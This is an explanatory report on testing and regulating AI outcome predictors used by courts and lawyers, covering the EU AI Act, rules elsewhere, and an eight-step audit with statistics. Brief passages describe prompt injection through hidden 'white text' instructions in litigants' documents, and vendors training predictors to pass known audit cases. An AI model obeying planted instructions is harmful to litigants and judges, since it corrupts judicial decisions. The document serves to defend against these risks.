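In 2017, the French appeal courts in Rennes and Douai held one of the few public trials of a commercial predictor. They tested Predictice, which estimated a claim's chance of success and the likely award. The judges found that it added little to the tools they already had and produced some absurd results, because it confused words that merely occurred in judgments with the reasons that had decided them. They detected this shortcut learning without any special method because they knew the law well enough to see that the answers were wrong.

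### Judges and arbitrators

Many people who work in courts started using general chatbots before they had rules for them. In a 2023 survey reported by UNESCO (2024), 44% of "judicial operators" already used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work, but only 9% said their organization had issued guidelines or provided training. Work can mean anything from translating a letter to drafting a judgment, so the survey does not show how many had asked a chatbot who should win.

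Most reported uses are for tasks other than prediction. Fortune (2024) described Argentine judges using LLMs to summarize their decisions in plain language, and AI translation at India's Supreme Court. UNESCO's draft guidelines also listed software that predicts decisions of the EU's Court of Justice, according to Burges Salmon's *UNESCO guidelines for use of AI systems in courts and tribunals*. Public evidence about court software often concerns speed. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* reports that AI tools increased case processing in Argentina by nearly 300%, but that figure doesn't measure whether the results were right.

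Some Chinese courts use programs that find similar past cases and warn judges when a proposed sentence departs from them. The warning is in effect a prediction of what other judges would do. In 2024 a court in Shenzhen introduced an LLM system that helps judges draft their decisions.

In the same year Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, ran a small test. The case depended on whether a robber who pointed a gun at a cashier had "physically restrained" him. Newsom asked three chatbots what the phrase meant, ten times each. The answers varied in detail but agreed on the main point. Repeating the question was a sensible way to check whether the answers were consistent, but it could not show whether rewording the question would have led to a different meaning.

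In arbitration, the parties agree to let a private decision-maker settle their dispute. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that need no hearing. It analyses the documents and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing it.

### Which court tools does the EU call high-risk?

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies its main testing requirements to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists these systems, which include AI meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. The list also covers similar tools for arbitration, mediation and other ways of settling disputes out of court.

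The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain where the boundaries lie. Helping with either task is enough, and the software does not have to recommend a decision. These are some of the Commission's examples:

| What the software does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Drafts judgments, including decisions on small claims | Yes |
| Suggests how precedents apply to the facts of a case | Yes |
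| Suggests text for repetitive cases, based on how similar ones ended | Yes |
| Recommends whether a claim is admissible | Yes |
| Sorts new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | No, exempt as a minor task |
| Lists facts that a judge's finished draft does not address | No, exempt as a check on human work |
| Searches case law by keyword | No |
| Assigns cases to judges by workload and specialization | No |

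A private lawyer's forecasting tool is not high-risk under this heading because, the Commission reasons, parties and their lawyers do not act on behalf of a court. The same applies to a party's hired experts, but a court-appointed expert may be covered. In Fortune's other example, the Brazilian government used ChatGPT to flag lawsuits that it should act on. It was following those lawsuits as a party, so the same use by an EU government would apparently fall outside the heading too.

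Whether a predictor is high-risk therefore depends on the customer. If a company sells the same predictor to a law firm and a court, only the court's use is high-risk, even though a bad forecast may lead the law firm's client to drop a good claim.

The Commission's examples don't include a program that shows a judge only a probability, such as an 80% chance of dismissal. Such a program would probably count, since suggestions based on the outcomes of similar cases do. But a company could argue that a predictor like the random forest of Katz and colleagues neither interprets nor applies the law, because it works from voting records without assessing the merits. If that argument succeeded, the predictors with the least connection to the law would be exempt from the duties.

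A judge might also want a prediction only as a warning after drafting a decision. The exemption for software that checks finished drafts applies only if the software neither suggests how to answer a factual question nor otherwise influences the judge's findings of fact. A program that predicts dismissal when the judge has drafted the opposite outcome comes close to suggesting an answer, so its maker could not be sure the exemption applies.

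The EU's high-risk category covers arbitration, because an award binds the parties, but usually not mediation, because the parties can reject the result. A service like the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator would therefore appear to be high-risk if it operated in the EU.

General chatbots are harder to classify because classification depends on the purpose the provider intended, and the best-known chatbots were not built for courts. Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who gives an existing system a new purpose that makes it high-risk takes over the provider's duties. A court that adopted a chatbot for drafting judgments might therefore have to test it. It is less clear how the rule applies when one judge pastes a case into a chatbot without telling anyone.

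All these classifications are provisional. The Commission published the draft guidelines in May 2026, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that there is no formal timetable for adopting them. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act.

### What does the Act require of a high-risk tool?

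Three articles deal most directly with testing. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system before putting it on the market, using measures and thresholds that the provider chooses in advance and that suit the system's purpose. For a judicial tool, the provider could measure how often immaterial edits to a case flip the prediction. It could instead use macro-F1 on published judgments, which would miss most of the problems that researchers have found by editing cases.

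Article 10 requires the data for training and testing to be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the provider must look for biases that could lead to discrimination. The data must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system, as far as the system's purpose requires. This requirement is probably the Act's best protection against giveaway text. A company that trained a predictor on facts from finished judgments and sold it to courts for use on new claims would have trouble showing that its data matched the setting.

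Detecting bias may require sensitive data, such as the ethnicity of real defendants. The Act now lets providers use such data if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice. A provider would not need this permission to change "white" to "Black" in the invented case of Daniel Reed, because that test uses no real person's data.

The third provision, *Article 15* (quoted from the European Commission's website), requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". In the instructions for use, the provider must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. This seems to cover errors such as misspellings in a witness statement, but the article sets no maximum flip rate and does not mention rewording. appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness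 and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act does not clearly define accuracy or robustness.

Article 15 also requires protection, where appropriate, against inputs designed to make a model fail. This would cover a litigant who searched for a synonym that reverses a prediction or hid instructions to the model in a document. The requirement fits ordinary advocacy less well, because a lawyer who writes a more persuasive argument is not attacking the system. Still, Suttle and Lillis found that the choice of advocate could change an LLM's decision.

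The Act also does not require a judicial tool to use only legally relevant facts. Its rules on bias would cover a predictor that gave women longer sentences for the same crime, but they would not obviously cover one that relied on paragraph numbers or favoured likeable defendants, unless the effect was to discriminate against a protected group.

### Who checks the tool, and from when?

Under *Article 43* of the Act, also on the European Commission's website, providers of judicial tools check their own systems, without an outside assessor. In this procedure, called internal control, they compare their quality management, documents and design process with the Act's requirements, and then declare that the system conforms. The authorities can investigate later. Of the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as those that identify faces, can need an outside assessment.

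Providers' self-assessments would be more informative if everyone used the same test. The Act allows for this through harmonised standards, which are technical documents written by European standards bodies. A provider that follows one is presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026), one standard for high-risk AI had appeared by October 2026, covering how a provider manages quality. The others were still in development, so providers had no official standard for measuring robustness.

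The missing standards are one reason the EU postponed the duties. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, moved the date for everything in Annex III to 2 December 2027. It also kept a generous exception for systems that are already on the market:

| System | When do the high-risk duties apply? |
|---|---|
| New judicial tool first sold after 2 December 2027 | Before it goes on the market |
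| Court's tool from before that date, with no significant change in design | By 2 August 2030 |
| Private arbitration body's tool from before that date, with no significant change in design | Never |
| Lawyer's forecasting tool | Never, under the draft guidelines |

The second row assumes that a court counts as a public authority, which seems safe. The exception also covers further copies of the same model, so a company that sells one copy to an arbitration body in November 2027 can keep selling the unchanged product for years without meeting the new requirements.

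For tools built on an LLM, the exception may not last that long. Companies replace their models often, and a new model can answer the same question differently. The regulation does not specify whether replacing the model counts as a significant change in design. If it does, most of these tools will lose the exception within a year or so. The regulation could even encourage a company to keep an old, less reliable model to avoid the duties.

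### Rules outside the AI Act

Other rules for courts are mostly shorter and weaker. In 2018 the Council of Europe, a human rights organization with more members than the EU, adopted a nonbinding ethical charter on AI in judicial systems. It sets out general principles, including non-discrimination and quality. UNESCO published its final guidelines for courts in December 2025. They contain 15 principles, including auditability and human oversight, according to OlarteMoure's *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary*. Outsiders can test an auditable system, but it may still go untested.

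China's Supreme People's Court issued opinions on judicial AI in December 2022. They direct courts to use AI only as an aid, however advanced it is, and never to let it decide in place of a judge. They also call for the systems' reasoning to be open to testing and verification. Brazil's National Council of Justice went further in 2025 with a resolution that binds most of the country's courts. It sorts judicial AI by risk and requires an impact assessment and regular audits for high-risk systems, including software that applies legal rules to the facts of a case.

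In England and Wales, the senior judiciary has published guidance for judges, most recently in October 2025. It advises against using public chatbots for legal analysis and tells judges to check any AI output. It also warns about "white text", which is instructions a party hides in a document so that software can read them but people can't see them. This is one of the few official references to manipulating a model through its input.

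In the United States, the rules vary by court. In 2025, California adopted a rule requiring any state court that allows generative AI to have a policy on its use, including reasonable steps to verify its output. The rule applies to judges only for tasks other than deciding cases. A separate, advisory standard covers their use of AI in deciding cases.

| Rules | Binding? | What they ask for |
|---|---|---|
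| EU AI Act | Yes, with the delays described above | Tests before sale, with measures chosen by the provider |
| Council of Europe charter | No | Quality and non-discrimination |
| UNESCO guidelines | No | Auditability and human oversight |
| Chinese Supreme People's Court opinions | Policy for courts, not a statute | Reasoning that people can test and verify |
| Brazilian resolution | Yes, for most courts | Impact assessment and audits of high-risk tools |
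| Guidance for judges in England and Wales | No | Judges check the output |
| California's rule and standard | Only outside deciding cases | Users verify the output |

None of these rules limits how often a prediction may change when the wording changes, or sets a minimum for how often it must change when a decisive fact changes.

Most rules rely instead on a person checking the answer. According to the AI Act's explanatory text, "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". A careful judge can catch an invented precedent this way. But a legal expert found no unsound analysis in any of the contradictory answers that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme collected, so a judge who saw only one of them would have had nothing to correct. The influence of ethnicity also appears only when someone compares two versions of the case. Human review is therefore a poor substitute for testing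 for these two faults.

### The case against heavier rules

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes delayed the requirements without fixing this. EU lawmakers partly agree. They write in the amending regulation that late standards and slow preparation by national governments had made compliance more burdensome than expected, and that keeping the original date risked increasing costs significantly.

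The most persuasive objection to testing duties for court software is that they could make purpose-built tools expensive or late, and overloaded judges may then turn to a general chatbot that nobody has tested for the purpose. Strict rules for one kind of tool could therefore leave litigants worse off. The objection is weaker if courts can easily control what their judges use, but UNESCO's survey suggests that in 2023 they had made little effort to do so.

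Another objection is that a legal test needs a reliable measure, and researchers have not yet agreed on one. In several published experiments, they marked as wrong some answers that a lawyer might defend, and in others they did not separate the effect of an edit from ordinary variation between runs. A law that set a maximum flip rate in 2024 might have rewarded predictors that gave the same answer in every case. These problems are a good reason not to write a number into a statute, but a weaker reason to have no duty to test, because a standard can change as the methods improve.

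Defenders of light regulation can also point out that nobody tests human judges this way. By the experimenters' assessment, the judges in the car accident experiment were right about half the time, and GPT-5 was right every time. Holding software to a standard that judges could not meet might prevent courts from using a tool that would reduce mistakes. However, a litigant can read the reasons for a judge's decision and appeal against it. Different judges also make different mistakes, whereas a single predictor used by every court in a country would make the same mistakes everywhere.

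The argument for leaving lawyers' tools unregulated is stronger, because a forecast binds no one and a lawyer can question it before advising a client. But a tenant who uses such a forecast directly has no lawyer to sue and is less likely to notice if it is wrong.

A lighter rule would make vendors publish their test results without requiring a particular score. Pre/Dicta's 85% figure would be more useful if buyers could also see how often judges granted the motions in the test. Vendors could still choose cases that make their tools look good, so the rule would have to specify at least who picks the cases and who determines the correct answers.

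## What should be tested before a predictor is used?

A predictor can score well on a test that cannot reveal its faults. Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan (2023), in *Promises and pitfalls of AI for legal applications*, argued that evaluations of legal AI were too weak to show whether it would transform the profession. They worried that a model may have seen the test material in training (contamination), that a test may not measure what it is supposed to (construct validity), and that results may change with the wording of prompts.

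In the same year, Medvedeva and McBride drew up a checklist for developers of legal outcome predictors. They recommend using data that suit the task, addressing explainability and designing the evaluation around the application. Developers of a tool for tenants, for example, should test it on text that tenants write.

Software engineers have long checked the parts of a program one at a time. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted this idea to language models and called the result CheckList. It has three types of test, which would look like this for the stolen drill:

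- A minimum functionality test uses simple cases with obvious answers, such as a two-line case in which Daniel Reed admits that he dishonestly took the drill to keep it.
- An invariance test makes an edit that should not affect the answer, such as misspelling "neighbour's".
- A directional expectation test makes an edit that should move the answer a known way, if it moves at all. If the drill's value rises from £40 to £4,000, the predicted sentence should not get shorter.

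Directional tests are especially useful in law because nobody has to work out the exact new sentence.

Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList to test software that classifies text as positive or negative. Google's commercial product failed on 76.4% of a set of simple sentences with negations, such as "I didn't love the food". The team behind one such commercial product also found new faults with CheckList, even after extensive testing of its own. These products date from 2019, so the failure rates are out of date, but the method works on any model that accepts text and returns an answer.

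### An audit in eight steps

The experiments on legal predictors suggest an audit along these lines:

1. Write down who will use the predictor, on which cases and for what purpose, and record the exact model version, prompt and settings. This step exposes a product that its maker tested for one purpose and sells for another. It can also show that nobody knows which model they are buying. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested consumer chatbots on 60 Indian contract cases, but could not identify the model behind Meta AI because WhatsApp did not display it.

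2. Collect documents that exist when the user will need the prediction, such as the claim form and the employer's reply. For an LLM, choose cases decided after its training data ends. A large drop from the advertised score suggests that the predictor relied on giveaway text, had memorized outcomes or needs facts that emerge only later. If only finished judgments are available, the auditor should first remove the giveaways, as Watson and colleagues did.

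3. Run every unedited case several times. This reveals a predictor that contradicts itself, and provides the repeat disagreement needed to interpret the next three steps.

4. Make immaterial edits, such as typos, synonyms, reordered sentences and different paragraph numbers. Two lawyers who have not seen the predictions should first confirm that the right answer stays the same. Flips beyond the repeat disagreement reveal dependence on wording or layout. Chen and colleagues also label each edit with the part of legal reasoning it targets, which helps to locate the fault.

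5. Vary extra-legal factors such as ethnicity, gender and wealth, with several phrasings of each. A consistent shift in one direction reveals bias.

6. Make material edits and give credit only if the answers before and after are both right. This reveals a predictor that ignores the law, such as one that convicts everybody.

7. Give lawyers the same documents and a realistic amount of time. If they also do badly, the documents may lack the necessary facts. If they do much better, the predictor is missing something that the documents contain.

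8. Repeat the audit after each model update, with some of the old cases and some new ones. Comparing the old cases one by one reveals new faults that the total can hide. If an update corrects 5% of the predictions and spoils another 5%, accuracy will not change at all.

A court can retest a predictor after an update only if it knows about the update. A draft of the Brazilian National Council of Justice's resolution on judicial AI (2025) would help by requiring electronic case systems to list the AI models they use, with version numbers. The list would have to be updated at least once a year and after any significant change.

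The audit also needs testing. In an early version of JudgeSense, the correct answer always came first when a model had to choose between two texts, so a model that always chose the first would have looked perfect. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version after a review and now publish the scores of simple rules, such as always picking the longer text. A legal auditor could likewise run each step of the audit on a program that always predicts "loss" and on one that uses only the document's length, and treat any step that either program passes as too easy.

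### Why 300 cases?

Suppose an auditor makes one immaterial edit to each of $n$ independent cases and sees no flips. If the true flip rate were $p$, the probability of this result would be $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the flip rate is below 1%, the auditor needs enough cases to make this probability at most 5% when $p$ is 1%:

$$0.99^n\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1$$

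So 299 cases are enough if none of them flips. If some do, the auditor needs more:

| Flips seen | Cases needed to support a rate below 5% | Cases needed to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 153 | 773 |

The auditor has to choose the number of cases in advance, because someone who keeps adding cases until the result looks good will be wrong more than 5% of the time.

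A zero-flip test can also fail a good predictor. One with a true flip rate of 0.5% has a 78% chance of flipping at least once in 299 cases. An LLM whose answers differ 2% of the time when the same case is run twice would almost certainly fail, even if the edits had no effect. Its developer could reduce this inconsistency by taking the majority answer from several runs, but the test would then be valid only if users also got the majority answer.

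Ten edits of one case provide less evidence than edits of ten different cases, because edits of the same case tend to give similar results. The prediction will probably survive all ten edits if the evidence against Reed is overwhelming, but several edits may change the prediction if the case is finely balanced.

Suppose any edit flips the prediction in 5% of a court's cases, and no edit flips it in the other 95%. An auditor who makes ten edits to each of 30 cases has a 21% chance ($0.95^{30}$) of including none of the fragile cases, and would then report 300 tests without a flip although the true flip rate is 5%. With 300 different cases, the chance of missing every fragile one would be about one in five million. If all ten edits to a case always give the same result, 30 cases without a flip show only that the flip rate is below 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

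Making ten edits to a case still helps show which kinds of edit cause trouble, but the auditor should count cases rather than edits when calculating confidence. The same problem arises when one judgment decides several claims. The British tribunal judgments that Watson and colleagues used average 2.5 claims each, so 300 claims might come from only 120 disputes.

### Clear cases can hide the close ones

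Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, separated the Strasbourg court's unanimous decisions from those in which the judges disagreed, treating each article an applicant invoked as a separate decision. On a strict version of macro-F1, their classifier, built on Legal-BERT, scored 69.3 on the 1,463 unanimous decisions and 53.7 on the 112 split ones. Its overall score of 68.0 gives almost no indication of how badly it did on the split decisions.

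An overall flip rate can mislead in the same way. If a predictor flips in 0.5% of clear cases and 20% of close ones, and 7% of all cases are close, its overall flip rate is only 1.9%. People with close cases probably have the most use for a prediction, so an auditor should report the flip rate for close cases separately.

Measuring how often predictions flip in close cases requires deliberately collecting such cases. If 7% of cases are close, a random sample of 300 would contain about 21, and finding no flips among those 21 would support only the claim that the flip rate in close cases is below 13%.

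The auditor also has to identify close cases without knowing how the judges will vote. The auditor could ask several lawyers to predict each outcome independently, and call a case close if they disagree. The predictor itself may be a poor guide to which cases are close, because Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.07) between how hard each split decision was for their classifier and how divided the judges were.

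### What should a 70% forecast mean?

A predictor is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes happen. If a calibrated predictor gives each of 100 claims a 70% chance of success, about 70 should succeed. A client cannot use an uncalibrated forecast to decide whether a claim is worth the cost.

The usual measure is expected calibration error. The auditor sorts the forecasts into groups by confidence and averages the gap between the confidence and the results:

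$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{share right}_b-\text{average confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in group $b$, and $n$ is the total. Suppose a predictor makes 100 forecasts with 70% confidence, of which 60 are right, and 100 with 90% confidence, of which 85 are right. The gaps are 10 and 5 points, so the error is 7.5 points.

Xu and colleagues' classifier had a calibration error (the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy) of 23.3 points on unanimous decisions and 29.9 on split ones. They reduced these to 3.0 and 8.0 with temperature scaling, which divides the classifier's raw scores by a number chosen on separate cases. For one of their models that number was 5.5, which would turn a confidence of 99.6% into 73% if there were two possible outcomes. The predicted outcome stays the same, so this simple fix makes the classifier's confidence more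 accurate without correcting any wrong predictions.

The remaining error was still much larger for split decisions, so a predictor that looks calibrated overall can be overconfident in these important cases. Overall calibration can also hide differences between groups. In the earlier example of two judges who grant 60% and 30% of motions, a predictor that always predicts a 45% chance of success is perfectly calibrated over all motions but is off by 15 points for each judge.

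Semo and colleagues asked legal experts to rate their confidence in each class action prediction from 1 to 5, and found that their model was better calibrated than the experts.

The share of an LLM's runs that name a party can be a very poor estimate of that party's chance of winning. Claude 3.5 usually named the same party in every run on the divided appeals that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme collected, but it agreed with the court only about half the time.

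Checking calibration takes many decided cases. With 100 forecasts of 70%, the margin of error is about nine percentage points, and reducing it to three takes about 900 forecasts.

### Different uses need different thresholds

When a forecast is used for advice, an auditor should count how often an immaterial edit moves it across the point where the client would act differently. A flip rate below 1% is not a sensible pass mark for this purpose. In the example of the two judges, the client should file the motion only if its chance of success is above 40%, the point where the expected gain covers the \$10,000 cost. An edit that lowers the forecast from 45% to 35% reverses the advice, but it doesn't count as a flip because failure is the likelier outcome both times. The same size of drop from 75% to 65% would leave the advice unchanged.

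A decision aid needs stricter limits. If a court decides 20,000 claims a year, a flip rate of 1% means the wording determines the prediction in about 200 of them. The aid also has to give reasons based on legally relevant facts, and an auditor can test whether those reasons affect the prediction. Suppose the software predicts a theft conviction and gives as its reason that Reed meant to keep the drill. The auditor changes the facts so that he did not mean to keep it and runs the case again. If the software still predicts a conviction for theft, the stated reason did not produce the prediction.

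| Use | What to require | What should rule a predictor out |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting many cases, as an insurer does | Calibration overall and for each type of case | Forecasts that are consistently too high or too low for one type |
| Advising a client | Calibration on comparable cases, and the right response to material edits | Rewording that often reverses the advice |
| Helping a judge decide | Correct answers before and after material edits, with reasons that pass the test above | A consistent effect of ethnicity or another extra-legal factor |

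General standards leave most of these choices to the organization. In its voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, NIST, the US standards institute, asks organizations to show that a system is valid and reliable and to document the limits of that evidence. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organization manages AI, so a certificate does not show that a particular predictor works. ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks, including how to prove it mathematically, but an auditor cannot use it to decide which edits are legally immaterial.

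Proposals for courts are more specific about procedure. Tsvetkova and Quiniou wrote an assessment tool for the Council of Europe with checks and safeguards for courts that buy, build or use AI. *AI for Justice*, produced by the United Nations Development Programme with two Indian organizations, gives Indian courts four assessments, which cover the court's readiness, the risk of the proposed use, the vendor, and the tool's performance after it is in use. A court needs a readiness score of at least 60% to proceed, and a vendor of a high-risk tool needs at least 60% on the technical questions.

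In a total score, good answers on one subject can make up for bad answers on another. The vendor assessment covers data, transparency, robustness, cybersecurity and legal compliance. If the five subjects counted equally, a vendor could score zero on robustness and 80% on the rest, and pass with 64%. A separate minimum for each subject would prevent this.

### Who should run the audit?

The company that built a predictor can test it cheaply and knows things that outsiders do not, such as which cases were in the training data, but it also wants to sell the product. Under NIST's framework, the assessors can be outsiders or internal experts who did not work directly on building the system. Internal testing can work, as shown by the team that used CheckList to find new faults, but a buyer can't tell whether a company has reported everything it found.

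Outsiders can do most of the eight steps without seeing the code. CheckList requires only inputs and outputs, and the draft from Brazil's National Council of Justice says audits must be practical without unrestricted access to source code. But outsiders need the vendor's help to keep the version fixed and to find out what data the model was trained on. A court has more bargaining power before it signs the contract, and UNDP advises courts to tell vendors before deployment that they will have to provide performance logs, documentation and benchmarks.

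Who picks the auditor also matters. An outside firm that the vendor hires and can replace has a reason to be lenient. A government ministry has a conflict of interest too, because the government is a party to many lawsuits and whoever decides which test answers count as correct can influence how judges decide. *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025), a report to the UN General Assembly on the independence of judges and lawyers, says the judiciary must be responsible for adopting any innovation that might affect judges' decisions. By the same reasoning, judges should control the choice of test cases and answers, even if an outside firm runs the tests.

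### Can a vendor train for the test?

A company that knows the test cases can train its predictor to pass them. Wang and colleagues trained a small model on pairs of Chinese cases. It scored almost perfectly on new pairs of the same kind, but it predicted a guilty verdict for every defendant when given only an accusation.

Training a predictor to pass a test can be legitimate. If a company teaches it to ignore ethnicity in 100,000 varied cases, the company may really have removed the fault. But training on only a few kinds of edit may correct the predictor's response to those edits and not to similar ones. An auditor can check for this by keeping some kinds of edit secret. If the prediction changes in 0.5% of cases after the published kinds of edit and in 8% after the secret ones, the published result is a poor guide to how the predictor will behave in use.

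Keeping a test secret also prevents outsiders from correcting its answers, and answers that were once correct can become outdated. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* deliberately includes a 2022 Indian judgment that the court recalled in late 2024, to see whether chatbots would point out the uncertainty. An auditor who missed the recall would wrongly mark down a chatbot that took it into account.

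A reasonable compromise is to publish the method and some examples in advance, use new cases for each audit, and release those cases afterwards for lawyers to criticize. If the predictor runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor receives the secret cases as soon as the test starts. The auditor should therefore not reuse them unless the contract prohibits the vendor from keeping them.

For forecasts, the vendor can deposit its predictions with the auditor before the court decides, and the auditor can score them when the judgments arrive. This is a better safeguard because nobody can train a predictor on outcomes that do not exist yet. But judgments can take years, settled cases never produce one, and no court will rule on the edited versions, so this safeguard cannot replace the tests of immaterial and material edits.

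### Should courts test predictors or ban them?

Some uses may be wrong however well the software performs. Satterthwaite argues that everyone is entitled to bring their case before a human judge, as part of the right to an impartial tribunal. If so, no test result could justify replacing the judge with a predictor. The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights has recommended banning AI that cannot comply with human rights law, and suspending the sale and use of high-risk systems until adequate safeguards exist.

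Someone who has waited three years for a hearing might disagree, and prefer a quick automated decision with a right to appeal to a judge. The same human rights treaty protects people from unreasonable delay. But a court can shorten delays in other ways, and Satterthwaite wants it to ask, before adopting AI, whether another solution would be less risky.

Rules can also combine testing with prohibition. Brazil's draft provides for audits of high-risk tools and bans any tool that ranks people by their behaviour, social status or personal traits to assess how plausible their rights or testimony are. A court must stop using a permitted tool if it finds discriminatory bias that it cannot remove. UNDP also recommends prohibition for one category in its risk assessment.

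For a tool that only advises a judge, the main worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer uncritically. Satterthwaite cites UNESCO's concern that judges may explain why they departed from the software's answer instead of explaining their decision. The eight steps cannot detect automation bias because they test the software without a judge.

### Are human judges the right standard?

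Judges disagree with each other, and experiments suggest that irrelevant facts can influence them. A predictor may therefore seem good enough if it is more consistent than judges are.

Human consistency is hard to measure, though. In the Strasbourg data, judges split on only about 7% of the decisions, but they discuss a case before they vote, so this does not show how often they would agree if each decided alone. In experiments where judges decide alone, they usually work under time pressure and without their clerks.

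Some faults should also be measured against a fixed standard, as well as against judges' performance. If judges give one ethnic group sentences that are 10% too long, software that reduces the excess to 5% would be an improvement, but that is a poor reason to accept the remaining 5% if the developer can remove it.

When a judge will make the final decision, the useful comparison is between judges with the predictor and judges without it. A court could run a trial with simulated cases that have clear right answers, show the predictions to half of the judges, and make some of the predictions wrong on purpose. Suppose judges are right 80% of the time alone, 95% after a correct prediction and 50% after a wrong one. If the predictor is right with probability $a$, it helps when

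$$0.95a+0.50(1-a)>0.80$$

This is true if $a$ is above two-thirds. In a group of cases where the predictor is right only half the time, the same judges would be right 72.5% of the time, so they would do better without it.
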